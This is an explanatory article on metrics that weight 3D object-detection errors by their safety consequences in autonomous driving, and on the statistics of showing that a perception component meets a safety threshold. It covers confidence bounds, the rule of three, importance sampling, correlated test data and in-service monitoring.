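IoU is harsh on small objects. If a detector places a pedestrian's box, 0.6 m wide, 0.6 m to one side, the IoU is zero. A 4.5 m car box that is 0.6 m too far forward still has an IoU of 0.76. The nuScenes benchmark, built on 1,000 recorded driving scenes of 20 seconds each, avoids this by measuring the distance between the centres of the two boxes, seen from above. It calculates average precision with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and takes the mean. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines the result with the quality of the hits:

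NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × (mean of five quality scores)

The five scores cover position, size, heading, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

### Equal overlap, unequal danger

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a truck ahead of the car to show that these scores don't distinguish between placing an object too far away and placing it too close. Suppose the truck is 12 m long and its rear is 20 m away. One detector places it 4 m too far away and another places it 4 m too close. Each predicted box overlaps the truck by 8 m, and the box and truck together cover 16 m, so both boxes have an IoU of 0.5. Both centres are also 4 m off, so NDS scores the two boxes the same.

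Suppose a car plans to stop 3 m behind a truck. If the truck's detected bounding box is 4 m too far away, the car aims for a point 1 m beyond the truck's rear and crashes. If the box is 4 m too close, the car stops 7 m short of the truck.

### Weighting objects by distance or collision course

The simplest correction weights each object by one divided by its distance, so an object at 5 m counts ten times as much as one at 50 m. But distance is a crude guide to danger because it ignores how objects are moving. An oncoming car 50 m away can arrive in under two seconds, while a car 5 m away in the next lane may keep that distance for an hour.

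Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort objects by whether they could hit the car before it can stop:

1. They calculate how long an emergency stop takes. At 15 m/s, with a processing delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 7.5 m/s², it takes about 2.2 seconds.
2. An object is an imminent risk if it would collide with the car within that time should both keep their speed and direction.
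3. It is a potential risk if the two could collide should they accelerate, brake or turn as hard as possible.
4. All other objects form the lowest rank.
5. They calculate recall separately for each rank.

They also change what counts as a hit. The predicted boxes have to cover at least 80% of the object in the image, but they may be too large and the class may be wrong, because the car only has to detect that something is there to avoid a collision.

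Calculating recall separately for each level of risk suits a safety test well, because detecting a hundred harmless cars cannot make up for missing a dangerous one. But dangerous cases are hard to find. In 24 sequences from Waymo's public driving data, Bansal and colleagues counted 27,973 labelled objects, of which 952 posed a potential risk and none posed an imminent one. They therefore could not calculate recall for imminent risks, which matters most. They conclude that testers need synthetic data that includes situations too dangerous to stage.

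Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, use a continuous weight instead of ranks. They calculate how far away the object is, how close it will pass if nothing changes, and how soon. Each of these values, x, becomes a score between 0 and 1, where Z is a limit that the user chooses:

score = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²)

They then combine the three scores:

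weight = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − passing score) × (1 − time score)

Safety-weighted recall divides the weights of the detected objects by the weights of all real ones:

safety-weighted recall = Σ predicted weights of hits / Σ true weights of all real objects

Suppose the distance limit is 50 m. An oncoming car on an exact collision course has a passing distance of zero, so its weight is 1. A car 40 m ahead that is pulling away gets only its distance score, 0.36. A detector that finds only the oncoming car has a safety-weighted recall of 1/1.36, or 74%. If it finds only the car pulling away, the figure is 26%. Ordinary recall is 50% in both cases.

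The weights in the numerator come from the detector's own estimates, so errors in those estimates can raise the score. If the detector misses the oncoming car but wrongly reports that the departing car is heading straight for the detector, the departing car's weight rises to 1 and the score is again 74%. Using the true weights for the hits would prevent this.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 m, and in 1,425 with 4 m. However, many of the detectors were nearly tied. In one example, the detector with the highest average precision fell to third place in the weighted ranking, but the top three had average precisions between 0.884 and 0.889 and weighted scores between 0.926 and 0.929. Differences this small could easily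 be due to chance. The experiments also did not test the detectors in a moving car's control loop, so the results do not show which ranking is safer to rely on.

Other metrics also account for the severity of the injury. In one scene in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a detector has a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%, but its safety score is zero because it missed a cyclist whom the car could kill, among other objects. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply the chance of a collision by its likely severity, and count the worst object 16 times and the next worst four times.

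### Requiring the box to cover the object

A metric can also judge the box itself. Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), which Liao and colleagues developed, sets two requirements. Seen from the car, the predicted box must cover the whole object, and seen from above, it must be no farther away than the object. USC multiplies a score for each:

coverage = area(P ∩ G) / area(G), measured in the camera's view

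distance ratio = [min(1, g₁/p₁) × min(1, g₂/p₂) × min(1, g₃/p₃)]^(1/3)

USC = coverage × distance ratio

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the distances from the car to the true box's nearest point, leftmost visible corner and rightmost visible corner. p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the distances from the car to the corresponding points on the predicted box.

The 2026 paper has "max" where this formula has "min", which must be a mistake. With "max", the far truck box would get a distance ratio of 1 and the near one would get 1.25, but the paper describes 1 as the highest value and gives it only to boxes that are no farther away than the object. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses "min" in an earlier version of the score, though only for the nearest corner and with an extra term for coverage seen from above.

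With the corrected formula, the far truck box gets a USC of 0.58 and the near one gets 1. The far box scores lower because it starts at 24 m instead of 20 m. At that distance it looks five-sixths as wide and tall as the truck, covers 69% of it, and has a distance ratio of about 0.83. The near box covers the truck completely and is no farther away than the truck.

But a detector that placed every object just in front of the bumper would also score 1, and the car could never move, as Liao and colleagues pointed out in 2022. They therefore average USC with NDS:

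NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mean USC)

The mean covers only detected objects, so missing a truck altogether does not lower it. Misses count mainly through mAP, which is half of NDS and therefore a quarter of the combined score, a small share for a metric meant to reflect collision risk.

USC also gives the same score to a box that is 1 m too close and one that is 10 m too close. For finer distinctions, Liao and colleagues use EC-IoU, a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the car. If the truck is treated as a line and the weight falls with the square of the distance, the far box scores 0.42 and the near box 0.58.

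Weighting errors by their consequences can change which design looks best. Liao and colleagues compared a car that used only its own lidar with one that also received lidar data from the roadside. With ordinary IoU matching, the roadside data raised mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. With EC-IoU matching, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The roadside data removed false alarms but tended to shift boxes slightly away from the car. Ordinary IoU penalises such a shift no more than a shift towards the car.

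### Comparing the planned paths

Whether a detection error matters depends on how the car responds to it, so some researchers measure the effect on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and average the distance between matching points on the two planned paths. A missed car in a distant lane then usually adds nothing to this average, and nobody has to choose a weight for it.

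However, this distance doesn't show whether an error makes the car drive on or stop. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner stops when given the true objects but drives on when given the detected ones. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the planner drives on when given the true objects but stops when given the detected ones. The distance between the two paths can be the same in both cases, although the car hits a pedestrian only in the first.

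The result also depends on the planner. If detecting cyclists never changes the planner's output, a detector can miss every cyclist without lowering its score. Some misses change the plan only later, when there is less time to react.

### Measuring the braking and steering an error demands

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units and need no planner. For an object moving at constant speed, they calculate the braking the car would need to avoid hitting it:

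a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in on the obstacle, R is the distance between them and t is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s has to brake at 2.0 m/s² from 60 m away, 4.4 m/s² from 30 m and 10.7 m/s² from 15 m. They take 10 m/s² as the limit of a car's brakes, so if the detector first reports the obstacle at 15 m, the car can't stop in time.

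They build three metrics from such calculations:

- For a missed object, the maximum deceleration rate is the hardest braking needed at any moment while the detector misses it. They call 4 to 6 m/s² critical and anything above that imminent.
- For a false alarm, the false speed reduction is the average braking demand multiplied by how long the false alarm lasts.
- For either error, the lateral evasion acceleration is the least sideways acceleration that would steer the car clear.

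The same detection error can be rated differently depending on whether the metric considers braking or steering. In one scene, the detector missed a car in the same lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. The braking demand reached the 10 m/s² limit, but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the collision.

The false speed reduction can reach physically impossible values, up to 200 m/s (720 km/h) on nuScenes. This happens because the formula adds up the braking demand at each moment of a recorded drive in which the car never reacted to the false alarm. If the car had reacted, it would have slowed down and the demand would have fallen. The metric is therefore better for ranking false alarms than for estimating how much speed a car would lose.

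Kaul and colleagues compared three detection systems. For cars on nuScenes, the system that combined lidar and camera had far fewer false alarms than a lidar-only system (3,440 against 36,239) and less than a tenth of the total false speed reduction, but it had more critical misses (919 against 696). They ran every system with the same confidence cut-off, which may suit one better than another. Lowering the cut-off for the combined system might remove some of its critical misses but also add false alarms.

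About 90% of these "critical" missed cars were not in the vehicle's path, and half of those were more than 20 m to the side. The metrics cover every object that the vehicle could physically reach within five seconds, regardless of lane, so they include oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. A stricter test, which assumes that each vehicle follows a single predicted path, cut the number of critical or imminent misses across all three systems from 2,946 to 47, but it can overlook collisions that would follow from a sudden turn. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding failures worth examining but say they are unsuitable for safety certification.

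### Whether the scores predict crashes

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested several metrics against simulated crashes. They trained eight lidar detectors and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 models. They put each model into the same driving system, which drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. Then they calculated how closely each metric correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's Driving Score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

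The table gives the strength of each correlation, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect straight line). The last column gives results from a separate study by the developers of USC.

| Metric | Collisions (Schreier and colleagues) | Driving Score (Schreier and colleagues) | Collision rate (Liao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (mAP) | 0.903 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.806 |
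| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | below 0.805 | – |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.770 | 0.784 | – |
| Mean USC | – | – | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | – | – | 0.925 |

All of these correlations are high. This helps developers because Schreier and colleagues needed only about four minutes to calculate the metrics for a model, compared with three days to test it in the simulator.

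The data cannot show which metric is best. If the 16 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.74 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.903, and 0.44 to 0.92 for 0.770. The gap of 0.004 between average precision and NDS is therefore too small to rank one above the other. Even the low result for planned paths might be partly chance, although a more sensitive test would account for the fact that every metric was applied to the same models. The models are also not independent, because each detector appears twice. With eight independent models, the interval for 0.903 would widen to 0.55 to 0.98.

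Two features of the experiment probably raised the correlations. It included half-trained models, which tend to be worse at everything, and this spreads the points along a line. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the metrics from the same simulated drives in which they counted the collisions, so if a detector missed a car and the system crashed into it, the miss affected both numbers. Developers normally score a detector on recordings of other drives, where the correlation is likely to be weaker. Schreier and colleagues cite earlier simulator studies that found little or no correlation between prediction accuracy on recorded data and driving performance.

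Weighting by distance brought the metric closer to the collision count but further from the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighted metric favours defensive driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route. This trade-off is the reason to pair a safety indicator with a usefulness requirement.

The poor result for planned paths comes from a single planner, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Another planner might react to different errors. The result supports the paper's conclusion that planner-based metrics should not be relied on alone, but it does not justify abandoning them.

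Liao and colleagues' result for NDS-USC is promising, but they were testing their own metric, and the evidence for it includes no independent test. The two studies also report different correlations for mAP, 0.903 and 0.699. That difference of about 0.2 is larger than the gap between mAP and NDS in either study, so a correlation measured in one experiment may not hold in another.

Changing the training and measuring the effect on collisions gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Liao and colleagues did this with SparseDrive, a single model that plans a path from sensor data. When they added EC-IoU to its training objective, the average collision rate over ten training runs fell by nearly 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team that chose by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions.

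This result is based on a small number of collisions. The model planned paths for recorded nuScenes scenes, and a collision means that a planned path ran into another road user's recorded position. The benchmark's validation set has about 6,000 annotated frames, so if the model makes one plan per frame, collisions fell from about seven to about five per run. Using ten training runs reduces the effect of randomness in training, but all ten were tested on the same few dangerous scenes. The model also never controlled a car, so other drivers could not react to it.

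### Why a correlation sets no acceptance threshold

Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, but not where the line is. Suppose three detectors have average precisions of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 and cause 30, 20 and 10 collisions in a test. The correlation is perfect, and it would still be perfect if they caused 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 collisions. In both cases the third detector is the best, but the correlation does not show whether it is safe enough to use.

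To find the score that corresponds to a collision rate regulators might accept, a team would have to extend a line fitted to the points far beyond the data, because each of Schreier and colleagues' models drove only about 54 km. The line would also apply only to the same planner, traffic and weather.

Liao and colleagues' own estimate shows how easily such an extension goes wrong. They consider an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year and ask how many would remain if cars received data from roadside sensors. They assume a correlation of −0.8 between mAP with EC-IoU matching and collisions, and estimate that a gain of 7.5 points would reduce the number to 2.67. To convert the correlation into a slope, they need to know how much collisions vary between detectors. They instead use the random variation in yearly counts at one intersection, which doesn't come from differences between detectors.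 For an intersection that starts with one collision a year, the same calculation gives −0.2 collisions a year. Liao and colleagues call their assumptions strong and the result an initial estimate, but the result is not usable even as an initial estimate.

Verbal labels for scores can also understate the danger of an error. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* divides its scores into five bands from "insufficient" to "excellent". The metric halves the score if the detector misses an object and a collision with it could cause serious injury. An otherwise nearly perfect detector would then score about 0.5, in the band labelled "good, low probability of minor injuries".

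Weighted scores are still averages, so a safety-weighted recall of 99% could mean that a detector found 99 objects on a collision course and missed the hundredth. For a pass/fail test, a team can use the same calculations to define a dangerous miss and then count how often one happens. For example, it could count the objects in the car's path that the detector reports too late for the car to avoid by braking on a wet road. The permitted number per hour would come from the hazard analysis, or from how often human drivers notice such objects too late.

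## Testing whether a component meets its threshold

Suppose a glucose sensor must place at least 85% of its low readings within 15 mg/dL of the true value, and 88% of the readings in a test are that close. The sensor has not yet passed. In a test of 200 readings, a sensor with a true rate of only 84% would score 88% or more about 7% of the time by luck. Evaluators therefore compare the threshold with a confidence bound, the limit that the true rate is unlikely to be beyond, given the size of the test. For a measured share p̂ and n independent readings, the usual approximation for 95% confidence is

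lower bound = p̂ − 1.645 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

| Readings | Measured share | Lower bound | Against 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88% | 84.2% | Fail |
| 500 | 88% | 85.6% | Pass |

With a measured share of 88%, the sensor needs about 320 readings to pass.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would get a result this good at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains for failure rates. It does not mean that the tested system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

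A good component can also fail by chance. A sensor with a true rate of 88% would fail the 500-reading test more than a third of the time, and the team would need over 1,000 readings to cut that risk to 10%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets a limit on both kinds of wrong verdict before calculating the number of test cases.

The approximation is unreliable when there are few failures. If 20 of 20 readings are close enough, it gives a lower bound of 100%, which 20 readings can't justify. The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the lowest true rate at which a result at least this good would still have a 5% chance. It is 86% for 20 out of 20 and about 85.3% for 440 out of 500, so the sensor still passes. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses exact bounds to calculate how many trials are needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if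 none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

All these bounds account only for chance. They assume that the team drew its test cases at random from the conditions of use, which is often untrue of existing test sets. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones. The large sample leaves almost no statistical uncertainty, so the researchers add some by hand to cover doubts about data quality. This is more honest than reporting the narrow bound alone, but they have to judge how much to add.

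### The rule of three

The most useful exact bound is for a test without failures. If a component fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* uses a hazard analysis to set a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the probability of failing to confirm a "no entry" sign. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 / (2 × 10⁻⁴), or about 15,000, approaches to a sign without a failure, which is 7,500 flights at two signs per flight.

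One failure raises the required number of approaches to about 23,700. A system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. If a team plans the shortest possible test, its system therefore has to fail far less often than the limit allows to be likely to pass.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a program needs three billion failure-free runs to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. It suggests proving mathematically that the program is correct for most inputs and testing only the rest. If a proof covered all but one input in 1,000, testing would only have to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ on the remaining inputs, which takes three million runs. The proof requires a formal definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for whether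 an image contains a sign.

### When the test would be too long

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce the distance test cars must drive, using automatic emergency braking as their example. They found that every approach had substantial gaps or shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

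The simplest way to shorten the required test distance is to demand less confidence. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise from the limits of a car's functions rather than from faults, uses 67% confidence in an example. Raising the confidence from 67% to 99% multiplies the required distance by about 4.2 (Betschinske and colleagues print 4.6, which does not fit their formula). But at 67% confidence, a system just worse than the limit passes about one time in three.

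Simulated trials cost little, but their results are valid only if the simulated world causes the same errors as the real one. Betschinske and colleagues consider current models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings too inaccurate to replace real driving. Replaying recorded drives avoids some of this problem when only the software has changed. If the new car's camera is different or mounted elsewhere, the old recordings no longer show what it would record.

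On a test track, testers can use real sensors and stage rare events. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example in which testers re-enact a rare traffic scenario 1,000 times, varying it at random to match recorded traffic. This assumes that the recordings capture how the scenario varies, and that the simpler surroundings of a track make no difference. If there are no failures, the formula in the example estimates a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. A pass/fail test should instead use the upper bound from the rule of three, which is 3 in 1,000.

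#### Testing the difficult cases more often

Importance sampling means testing difficult conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each failure gets a weight:

weight = share of the condition in operation / share of the condition in the test

Suppose low sun affects 1% of approaches to a sign, and a team recreates it in half of its 10,000 tests. Each failure in low sun then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02. If the system fails 50 times in low sun and never in other conditions, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 10⁻⁴.

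That is half the limit, but the system has not passed, because the 5,000 failure-free tests without low sun show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below 6 × 10⁻⁴, three times the limit. Importance sampling helps only if the team knows where the failures are and has other reasons to trust the system in the remaining cases.

A search can also miss a type of failure. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where a search can easily overlook the third and so misestimate the failure probability. Importance sampling has been more successful at finding failures than at measuring their rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that related search methods found rare failures of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation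 that plain random testing missed.

#### Splitting the target

A hazard often requires two things to happen, and a team can measure them separately. Suppose a car is allowed to fail to brake for an obstacle at most once in a million kilometres. Showing this directly takes three million failure-free kilometres. If ordinary driving data show that such obstacles appear at most once in 10,000 km, the car can be allowed to miss one in 100 of them. The team can show that the car meets this limit with 97.5% confidence by staging 368 encounters without a miss. If the obstacle rate also has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95%. The method assumes that staged obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones, and that the new system does not change how often the car meets them.

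Splitting a target over scenarios can lengthen the test. Suppose 10% of approaches to a sign take place at night. A team could allow a failure rate of 10⁻³ at night and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ by day, for an overall rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. It would need 3,000 failure-free approaches at night and 27,000 by day, twice as many in total as a single test of the normal mix would need. In return, the team would get a separate result for each condition, which would remain useful if the aircraft later flew more at night.

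Two redundant channels can reduce testing much more. If they fail independently, each channel's failure rate can be as high as the square root of the limit, about 1.4%, and demonstrating that rate takes only about 210 failure-free trials per channel. But a shared cause of failure, such as fog, invalidates the calculation.

Teams can also learn from near misses, which are more common than accidents. Betschinske and colleagues describe researchers who measured how close cars came to colliding and extrapolated to actual collisions. The researchers' predictions agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting accidents would. However, the results depended heavily on how they measured closeness, and the method assumes that the pattern in near misses extends to collisions.

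#### Combining evidence

Bayesian methods let an assessor add earlier evidence, such as experience with a similar system, by stating how confident they were before the test. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of this prior confidence and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the limit for "no entry" signs. The worst assumption for the remaining 20% is that the rate is just above the limit. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the system meets the limit after about 8,700 failure-free approaches. If the assessor had been only 50% sure beforehand, it would take about 16,400, which is more than with the rule of three.

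The saving therefore comes from the initial 80%, which somebody has to justify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that high initial confidence can make testing feasible, but notes that all the tests must use the same software version. Betschinske and colleagues are more cautious because there is no standard way to turn experience with an older system into a starting probability, and a small software change can alter behaviour a lot.

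Most safety arguments also contain evidence that nobody can express as a rate, such as a review of the training data or a demonstration that a monitor recognises unfamiliar images. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, observe that industry does not normally have, or need, complete statistical evidence for a whole system. Engineers combine numbers for selected parts with reasoned argument for the rest. This is sensible, but it does not produce a failure rate with a known confidence level.

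### Many images of one scene

Every calculation so far assumes independent trials. Ten readings from one patient provide less information than one reading from each of ten patients, because a sensor that sits badly on one arm may get all ten wrong. If a test has m readings from each patient, the effective sample size is

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar the results from one patient are. It is 0 if they are no more similar than results from different patients, and 1 if each patient's readings are either all correct or all wrong.

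Suppose the 500 glucose readings come from 50 patients with ten readings each, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample size is 500 / 2.8, or about 179. The lower bound falls from 85.6% to 84.0%, so the sensor fails. It would fail even if ρ were 0.07.

Images from video can be much more alike. If a team tests 15,000 images without a miss, but 12 come from each approach, it has tested only 1,250 approaches. If the network gets either every image in an approach right or every one wrong, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.24%, not 0.02%. A team can avoid this problem by counting whole approaches, drives or patients as its trials, and by spending its budget on new ones instead of more data from the old ones.

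Counting whole drives may not remove all the dependence between test results. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software failures cluster. Conditions may stay difficult for a while, or one error may corrupt the software's memory and cause others. In some of their calculations, a series of tests with no failures gives an assessor less confidence than a series with a few. One likely reason is that a perfect record could mean the tests were all alike, whereas scattered failures suggest they varied.

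### Passing overall and failing in one condition

Herd and colleagues tested an object detector on 10,000 road images and calculated its recall for people in different weather and light:

| Condition | People detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% |

Fewer than one person in 1,000 in the test data appears in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all 22 of them, its overall recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points.

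Herd and colleagues treat the result for foggy days mainly as a lack of data, and suggest collecting more or keeping the system out of such conditions. But the data may already be enough to show that recall is lower in fog. If the 22 people are independent trials, the upper 95% bound on recall is 42%, well below the figure for clear days. Several of them may appear in the same image, though, which would make the evidence weaker.

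Herd and colleagues' method weights the result in each condition by how often the condition occurs. This gives the same overall recall of 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for how little is known about the rare conditions. The method depends on each result being labelled with the correct condition. When they deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, even a small number made the detector look noticeably better in fog.

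The same problem arises with groups of people. The FreeStyle Libre 3 met the 85% limit for low readings in adults but fell short in children. If children had supplied one low reading in ten, the combined figure would have been 87.5%, which would have hidden the children's shortfall.

The remedy is to set a criterion for each group or condition that matters, each of which needs its own full-sized test. Five yes/no conditions, such as rain and darkness, make 32 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every combination takes about 9,600 failure-free trials in total.

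### Whether a lidar target carries over to rain

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, published in October 2026, Milin Patel and Rolf Jung tested whether a target met in clear weather also holds in rain for detectors that find cars in lidar data. They treat rain and long distance as possible triggering conditions, which are conditions that can cause the vehicle using the detector to react hazardously.

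Their target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, averaged over frames (single lidar scans). The test had four steps:

1. They trained four networks on each of the KITTI and nuScenes datasets and kept a detection only if at least three of the four networks agreed on it.
2. They gave each detection an uncertainty value. One version measured how much the networks disagreed about the box, and the other how unsure they were that a car was there.
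3. On data from one condition, they chose a cut-off for uncertainty that kept the share of wrong detections within the limit, with 95% confidence.
4. They applied the same cut-off in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share there. The target held if the whole interval was within the limit, failed if the whole interval was above it, and otherwise remained undecided.

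The study fixed limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and added 5% and 10% for exploration. It compared near objects with far ones, clear weather with rain, and the two datasets with each other, and repeated each comparison with five random divisions of the data.

When they counted each frame as an independent trial, 168 of 240 results were clear passes or failures. At the 1% limit, the target failed in all five divisions only when they moved a cut-off from nuScenes to KITTI, and it never failed after a change of weather. At the 10% limit, it usually failed after a move to far objects or to rain. The table shows how the detections changed in four of the moves that led to failures. AUROC here measures how well the uncertainty value separates wrong detections from correct ones.

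| Change | Wrong detections before any cut-off | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% → 51% | 0.729 → 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

In the last two rows, AUROC rose although the target was not met. In rain, the uncertainty value ranked detections as well as before, but there were more wrong detections to reject. A team that checked only AUROC would have concluded that rain made no difference.

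Even in the tests that met the 1% target, the detector accepted at most 29% of its correct detections, so the car would have missed most of the vehicles around it. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a second target for missed objects.

However, the frames are not independent, because nuScenes takes one every half second. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of the 240 results were clear, and all 5 were passes at the 10% limit. For a 1% limit, the exact version of the rule of three requires at least 299 recordings to choose a cut-off and at least 368 to test it, all of them error-free. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of which show rain in daylight.

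The study's firmer result is therefore that two of the best-known driving datasets are too small to show whether the target fails in rain. The frame-based results are a good reason to suspect that targets do not carry over from clear weather to rain, but the rainy recordings also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, and the study covered only one type of network.

### Combining several criteria

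A component usually has to meet several criteria, and a team can either require it to pass each one or require a weighted sum of its scores to reach a threshold. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night, and the threshold is 95%. If day is weighted at 90% and night at 10%, the detector scores 96.1% and passes. If it has to reach 95% in each condition, it fails. A weighted sum is acceptable only where a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, which is rarely true of two hazards that affect different people.

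Requiring a component to pass every criterion does not make a bad component more likely to pass. A component that violates one criterion has at most a 5% chance of passing that criterion, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But the requirement does make good components more likely to fail. If a good glucose sensor has a 90% chance of meeting each of the seven accuracy limits in the FDA rule, and the results are independent, it has only a 48% chance of meeting all seven. The maker should raise that chance by running a larger study rather than by loosening the limits.

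The danger is greater when each pass counts separately. Suppose a company tests a detector in 20 kinds of weather and approves it for those in which it passes. If the detector is slightly too weak in all 20, the chance that it passes at least one test by luck is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Patel and Jung correct for multiple tests by dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results the safety argument relies on. With 20 results, each test must have 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% then takes about 600 trials without a failure, twice as many as at 95% confidence.

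Repeating or extending a failed test has the same effect. A component just below the threshold that gets five separate attempts has a 23% chance of passing at least one. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a standard test does not allow an extension after a bad result. Sequential tests, in which the team checks the evidence as it arrives, do allow extensions, but they have to be designed that way from the start. They rarely shorten the test for a system that has no failures, but one failure does not force the team to start again.

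### Tuning to the test

Suppose developers build 20 versions of the glucose sensor's software, each with a true rate of exactly 85%, and test them all on the same 500 readings. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will score about 88% on average, by luck. Its lower bound is 85.6%, so it appears to pass. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

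Developers can also improve a score in ways that don't carry over to real use. If they know that the test films the signs at five airports, they can train the network on pictures of those airports. The miss rate will fall in the test but may not fall elsewhere. Meeting the threshold is therefore a sign of safety only if developers haven't tuned the network to the test.

The first remedy is to use separate data for training, choosing between versions and the final test. Patel and Jung did this for their cut-offs, whereas in an earlier paper they had used all their data to choose thresholds and had none left to test them. All the data from one recording or patient has to stay in the same set. If one frame is in the training data and the next, nearly identical one is in the test data, the network is in effect being tested on an example it was trained on.

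The second is an independent tester who keeps the final test data secret and reports only a pass or a fail. Developers still learn a little from each verdict, so the tester should limit the number of attempts, record every one and replace the data after a few. New test data are expensive, particularly for rare hazards, so there is a constant temptation to reuse the old data.

### Monitoring in service

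Conditions in service may differ from those in the test, so a company also has to check its indicators after release. UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles and similar products, calls them safety performance indicators. Each one links a measurement and its limit to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt, and the company has to investigate and may have to restrict the system.

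The limit on monthly failures has to allow for chance. Suppose aircraft with the sign detector pass 30,000 "no entry" signs a month. At the permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the system would fail to confirm about six of them. If the operator investigates whenever there are 11 or more failures in a month, a system exactly at the permitted rate triggers a needless investigation in about 4% of months. If the failure rate doubles, the operator has a 65% chance of noticing in the first month. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more needless investigations.

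The system confirms a sign if it detects the sign in at least six of 12 images. The operator could count signs confirmed with only six or seven detections, as well as failures. These narrow successes are more common than failures, and a rise in their number would give an earlier warning.

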